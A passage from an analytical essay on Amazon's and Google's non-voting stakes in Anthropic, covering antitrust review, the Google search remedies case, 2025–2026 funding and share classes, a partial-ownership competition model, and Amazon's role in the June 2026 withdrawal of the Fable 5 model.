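The notification rules gave Amazon and Google a reason to prefer shares without votes. An exemption covers investors who buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares purely as an investment, according to a legal note on Mondaq, but a competitor with a right to advise management would struggle to use it. If the stakes had carried votes, the companies would probably have had to notify Khan's FTC and wait. FTC staff gave "increased merger scrutiny" as one reason partnerships of this kind had become prominent again.

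A 2021 FTC study counted 616 acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made over about a decade without reporting them. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold, so some other rule or exemption must have applied. Khan said at the time that the FTC might have created loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar". The count does not show why the companies chose the terms they did.

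The history of Anthropic's shares supports a different explanation, that its founders wanted to limit investors' power. They planned to do so in 2021, before either cloud provider had invested. The stock that FTX bought also carried no votes, though a cryptocurrency exchange had little reason to fear a merger review of an AI investment. Giving up votes also gave the cloud providers little protection from review abroad, since the CMA could review non-voting stakes and did review both of theirs.

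These explanations are compatible. Anthropic may have withheld votes to protect its independence, and Amazon and Google may have accepted because the terms also spared them a filing. In its orders, the FTC asked every company for its strategic reasons, so the agency probably holds the best evidence. The documents quoted in its report mention cloud sales, access to models and chip development, and none gives avoiding review as a motive. But so much is blacked out that this is only weak evidence against that motive. On the public evidence, avoiding review is a plausible motive for the investors, but it isn't needed to explain Anthropic's choice.

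Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024 is clearer evidence that companies adjust their formal rights with regulators in mind. Microsoft told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Reuters reported that Microsoft gave up the seat to stave off antitrust scrutiny. The timing supports Reuters's account, since the CMA was then examining the partnership, but both accounts could be true.

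Microsoft seems to have lost little by giving up its observer seat. OpenAI would keep sending it information and planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors. The move did not affect US notification, because an observer seat is not a voting security. It made Microsoft's role look smaller to authorities that examine influence more broadly, but the CMA still found a high level of influence eight months later. This suggests that a large investor can give up a formal right with little loss when a contract gives it much of the same information. It is weaker evidence about why Amazon and Google never had votes.

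### The Google search case

The only direct attempt by US authorities to undo one of these stakes came in a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. That November the Justice Department proposed, among other remedies, that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have covered Anthropic. The department argued that Google could use such stakes to control the next challenger to its search engine.

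Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder for it to raise money, which would benefit larger AI companies, including Google. This objection counts against the view that the stake is simply a threat to the lab, but Anthropic needs billions of dollars and has an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor.

In March 2025 the department withdrew the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for a fast-changing industry. It asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. In his remedies decision that September, Mehta did not make Google sell Chrome or the stake it still holds in Anthropic. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and its Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He reasoned in part that AI chatbots, which include Anthropic's Claude, had begun to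 offer Google real competition.

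## Larger stakes, the Anthropic listing and the dispute over independence, 2025 to 2026

Mehta's ruling left Google free to buy more of Anthropic. Amazon and Google each put more money into the company in 2026 than in all previous years combined. By then, several of its other suppliers were also buying shares.

### The new money

In November 2025 Microsoft, for years OpenAI's main backer, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure.

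Google followed in April 2026 with a promise of up to $40 billion. It would pay $10 billion at once and the other $30 billion if Anthropic met milestones, Fortune reported. The contracts that Anthropic published for its listing allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, and the terms of Amazon's funding refer to units of computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the figures.

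Such conditions can affect a lab's priorities even when the investor has no vote. A revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to release a model early, which is the kind of pressure its founders had feared from investors. The pressure is probably mild, since Anthropic wants the revenue anyway.

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon added $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock to its original $8 billion, and it could invest another $15 billion under a financing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

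Anthropic raised the last large sum at its listing, when it sold $26 billion of shares to seven chosen buyers alongside the public offering, at the public price of $83. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing that Anthropic relies on. Google's purchase reduced the funding left under its earlier agreement, so the $10 billion cannot simply be added to the $40 billion.

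Broadcom also lends to Anthropic, so, like the cloud providers, it helps finance its own customer. It leases chips to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it.

### Class N and the 12% limit

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. The public bought Class A, which has one vote per share. Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one.

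The other three classes carry votes but no economic rights. Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote on only a few matters.

A Class N share generally converts to a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Because the buyer receives an ordinary voting share, Amazon can sell at the full market price, but it cannot convert its shares to gain votes for itself. Such sales don't reduce the founders' voting majority, since Class F always carries 50.1%.

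After the listing, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, and Google held 1.77 billion, or 13.4%. Lichtenberg valued the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion, based on a price of $83 a share. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion in total, including Google's purchase at the listing.

Amazon's notes convert into about 1.84 billion Class N shares, at an implied price of roughly $3.37 each, but only while its stake does not exceed 12% of Anthropic. Amazon chose not to waive that limit, and the notes converted into 293 million shares at the listing. The remaining notes, which cover about 1.55 billion shares, can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit. Anthropic repays in cash any that are left at maturity. If they all converted, Amazon would own 3.48 billion of 14.77 billion shares, or 23.6%.

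The 12% limit and Amazon's 14.6% holding are probably percentages of different totals, which would explain how the holding can exceed the limit. The 14.6% is a share of the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the listing. The limit must use a larger total, because the shares Amazon received for its preferred stock alone were 12.4% of 13.2 billion, so it could not have converted any notes under a 12% limit on that total. If Amazon converted right up to the limit, the total was about 16.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors gets 18.1 billion by adding every share that Anthropic's staff plans and notes could still create, so the limit's total could include some of those shares.

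The limit does little to reduce Amazon's financial exposure to Anthropic. At a share price of $83, the shares Amazon can still claim are worth about 25 times their conversion price, so Amazon gains and loses almost as much as if it already owned 23.6% of the company.

### The case for independence

Amazon and Google cannot vote on who runs Anthropic, and no buyer of the public shares could take it over, because the Trust elects most of the directors and the founders would outvote an investor that owned every Class A share. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This weakens the trustees without giving Amazon or Google any power.

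Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, before the listing brought in more. Colson's scenario, in which a lab short of cash accepts a technology company's capital on any terms, looks remote for now.

Anthropic also does not depend on one supplier. In a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and more from SpaceX. It sells Claude through the three largest clouds. Amazon and Google each have a strong interest in Anthropic using their own chips, so either would stand to gain if the other threatened Anthropic.

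This is a good argument that no single investor controls Anthropic. It's weaker against the idea that Anthropic depends on its competitors as a group, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all have AI businesses. AWS also remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

### The case for influence

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing. Spread evenly, they come to nearly $28 billion a year, about 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash the company had in October.

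A customer's main leverage over a supplier is the threat to leave, and Anthropic has given up much of that leverage for years to come. Its cloud providers also depend on Anthropic, because a provider that has built data centres for a customer of this size would struggle to replace that customer quickly.

Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through the cloud providers' marketplaces, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then made up about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, which implies a fall to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic's dependence on these marketplaces may have peaked, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

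In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, may learn things that help them improve their own models, and may keep scarce computing capacity for themselves or give it to other labs they have invested in.

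Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that any of this has happened. Still, it is in tension with Amodei's 2024 claim that Anthropic's deals were "worlds apart" from OpenAI's. Khan, who opened the FTC's study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. She had long held this view, but Anthropic's filing now supports her description of the conflicts, though not her conclusions about harm.

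Most of this leverage comes from the contracts for computing and distribution, so it would remain even if Amazon and Google sold all their shares. The shares matter more for their effect on the investors' incentives.

### How a silent stake can soften competition

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) provides a way to estimate how much a stake in a rival softens competition. O'Brien and Salop use the term "silent financial interest" for a share of the rival's profits that brings no say in its decisions.

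A company with no stake in its rival tries to maximise its own profit. A company that owns a share b of the rival tries to maximise:

own profit + b × the rival's profit

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so b is 0.134. Suppose a price cut on Gemini would add $10 million to Google's own profit and take $100 million from Anthropic's. (Anthropic can lose more than Google gains because Google also charges its existing customers less.) Google would cut the price if it had no stake in Anthropic, but with the stake it also bears $13.4 million of Anthropic's loss. The cut would leave Google $3.4 million worse off, so it keeps the higher price and customers pay more.

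The effect is modest, because the stake deters Google only from moves that cost Anthropic more than about seven and a half times what Google gains. If Anthropic stood to lose only $50 million, Google's part of the loss would be $6.7 million, and Google would still cut the price. A merged company would reject both price cuts, because it would bear all of Anthropic's loss.

O'Brien and Salop compared such effects using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares. A merger between companies with 20% and 30% of a market raises the index by 2 × 20 × 30, or 1,200 points. For a silent stake, they replace the 2 with b, which is 0.134 for Google's stake. With the same invented market shares, that stake would add 0.134 × 20 × 30, or about 80 points, 6.7% of the merger's effect. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators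 presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, so 80 points would be just below the threshold.

The difference is so large partly because a non-voting stake changes only the investor's incentives. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it gains nothing by competing less hard against Gemini. After a merger, each product's managers would have a reason to compete less hard against the other.

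The model also gives the strongest economic argument for withholding votes. If Google owned the same 13.4% but fully controlled Anthropic, it could make Anthropic raise its prices to help Gemini while bearing only 13.4% of the profit Anthropic lost. O'Brien and Salop's formula then replaces the 2 with b + 1/b, which is about 7.6, so by that measure a small stake with complete control would be nearly four times as harmful as a merger.

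The 13.4% figure probably understates Google's interest in Anthropic's success, because Google also earns money by renting chips to Anthropic and selling Claude on its cloud. For Amazon, 23.6% is a better value of b than 14.6%, since Amazon will also profit from its unconverted notes. Using that value would bring the effect to about 12% of a merger's.

All of this depends on whether the people who set prices for Gemini or Amazon's Nova models consider their employer's shares in Anthropic. Nobody has published evidence that they do. The same incentive gives Anthropic some protection, because a cloud provider that severely limited its chip supply or dropped Claude from its marketplace would reduce the value of its own stake.

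### The warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order took Anthropic's best models off the market after a warning from Amazon. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a flaw in the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's most advanced models, not just Anthropic's.

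The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says the company got a call giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat. An official says the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

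Amazon told GeekWire that governments often ask for its advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests in response to a request. There could have been both a request for feedback and a chance remark on a scheduled call.

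Amazon's shareholding explains little of this. Jassy didn't need an investor's rights to talk to the White House. The controls also threatened the value of Amazon's stake, shortly after Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and a company that cared only about that stake would have kept quiet. Amazon sells competing models, so it had a possible motive for hurting Anthropic, but Jassy's remark about every lab's models and Amazon's early notice to Anthropic suggest that this wasn't its reason.

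Amazon's access to the model mattered more, because its researchers had to find the flaw before Jassy could report it. But Anthropic had already released Fable to the public, so a company without shares in Anthropic could have tested it too. The government might also have acted without Jassy. Axios, as cited by GeekWire, reported that Amazon was one of at least five companies that raised concerns with officials that Thursday. Nellis (2026), in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who did so.

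Amazon's public standing was the main thing that set it apart. Few chief executives can raise a problem with the White House and discuss it with the Treasury secretary the same day. Jassy also had a receptive audience, since Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, and other officials were in a long dispute with Anthropic over its Pentagon contract. The shares may have helped indirectly, because officials had more reason to believe a warning from a company with billions invested in Anthropic than from a mere competitor.

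The episode is therefore poor evidence that Amazon's stake gives it influence over Anthropic's decisions. It does show a limit to the protection Anthropic's share classes provide, since they kept Amazon out of the boardroom but did not affect what Jassy told the government or what the government then did.
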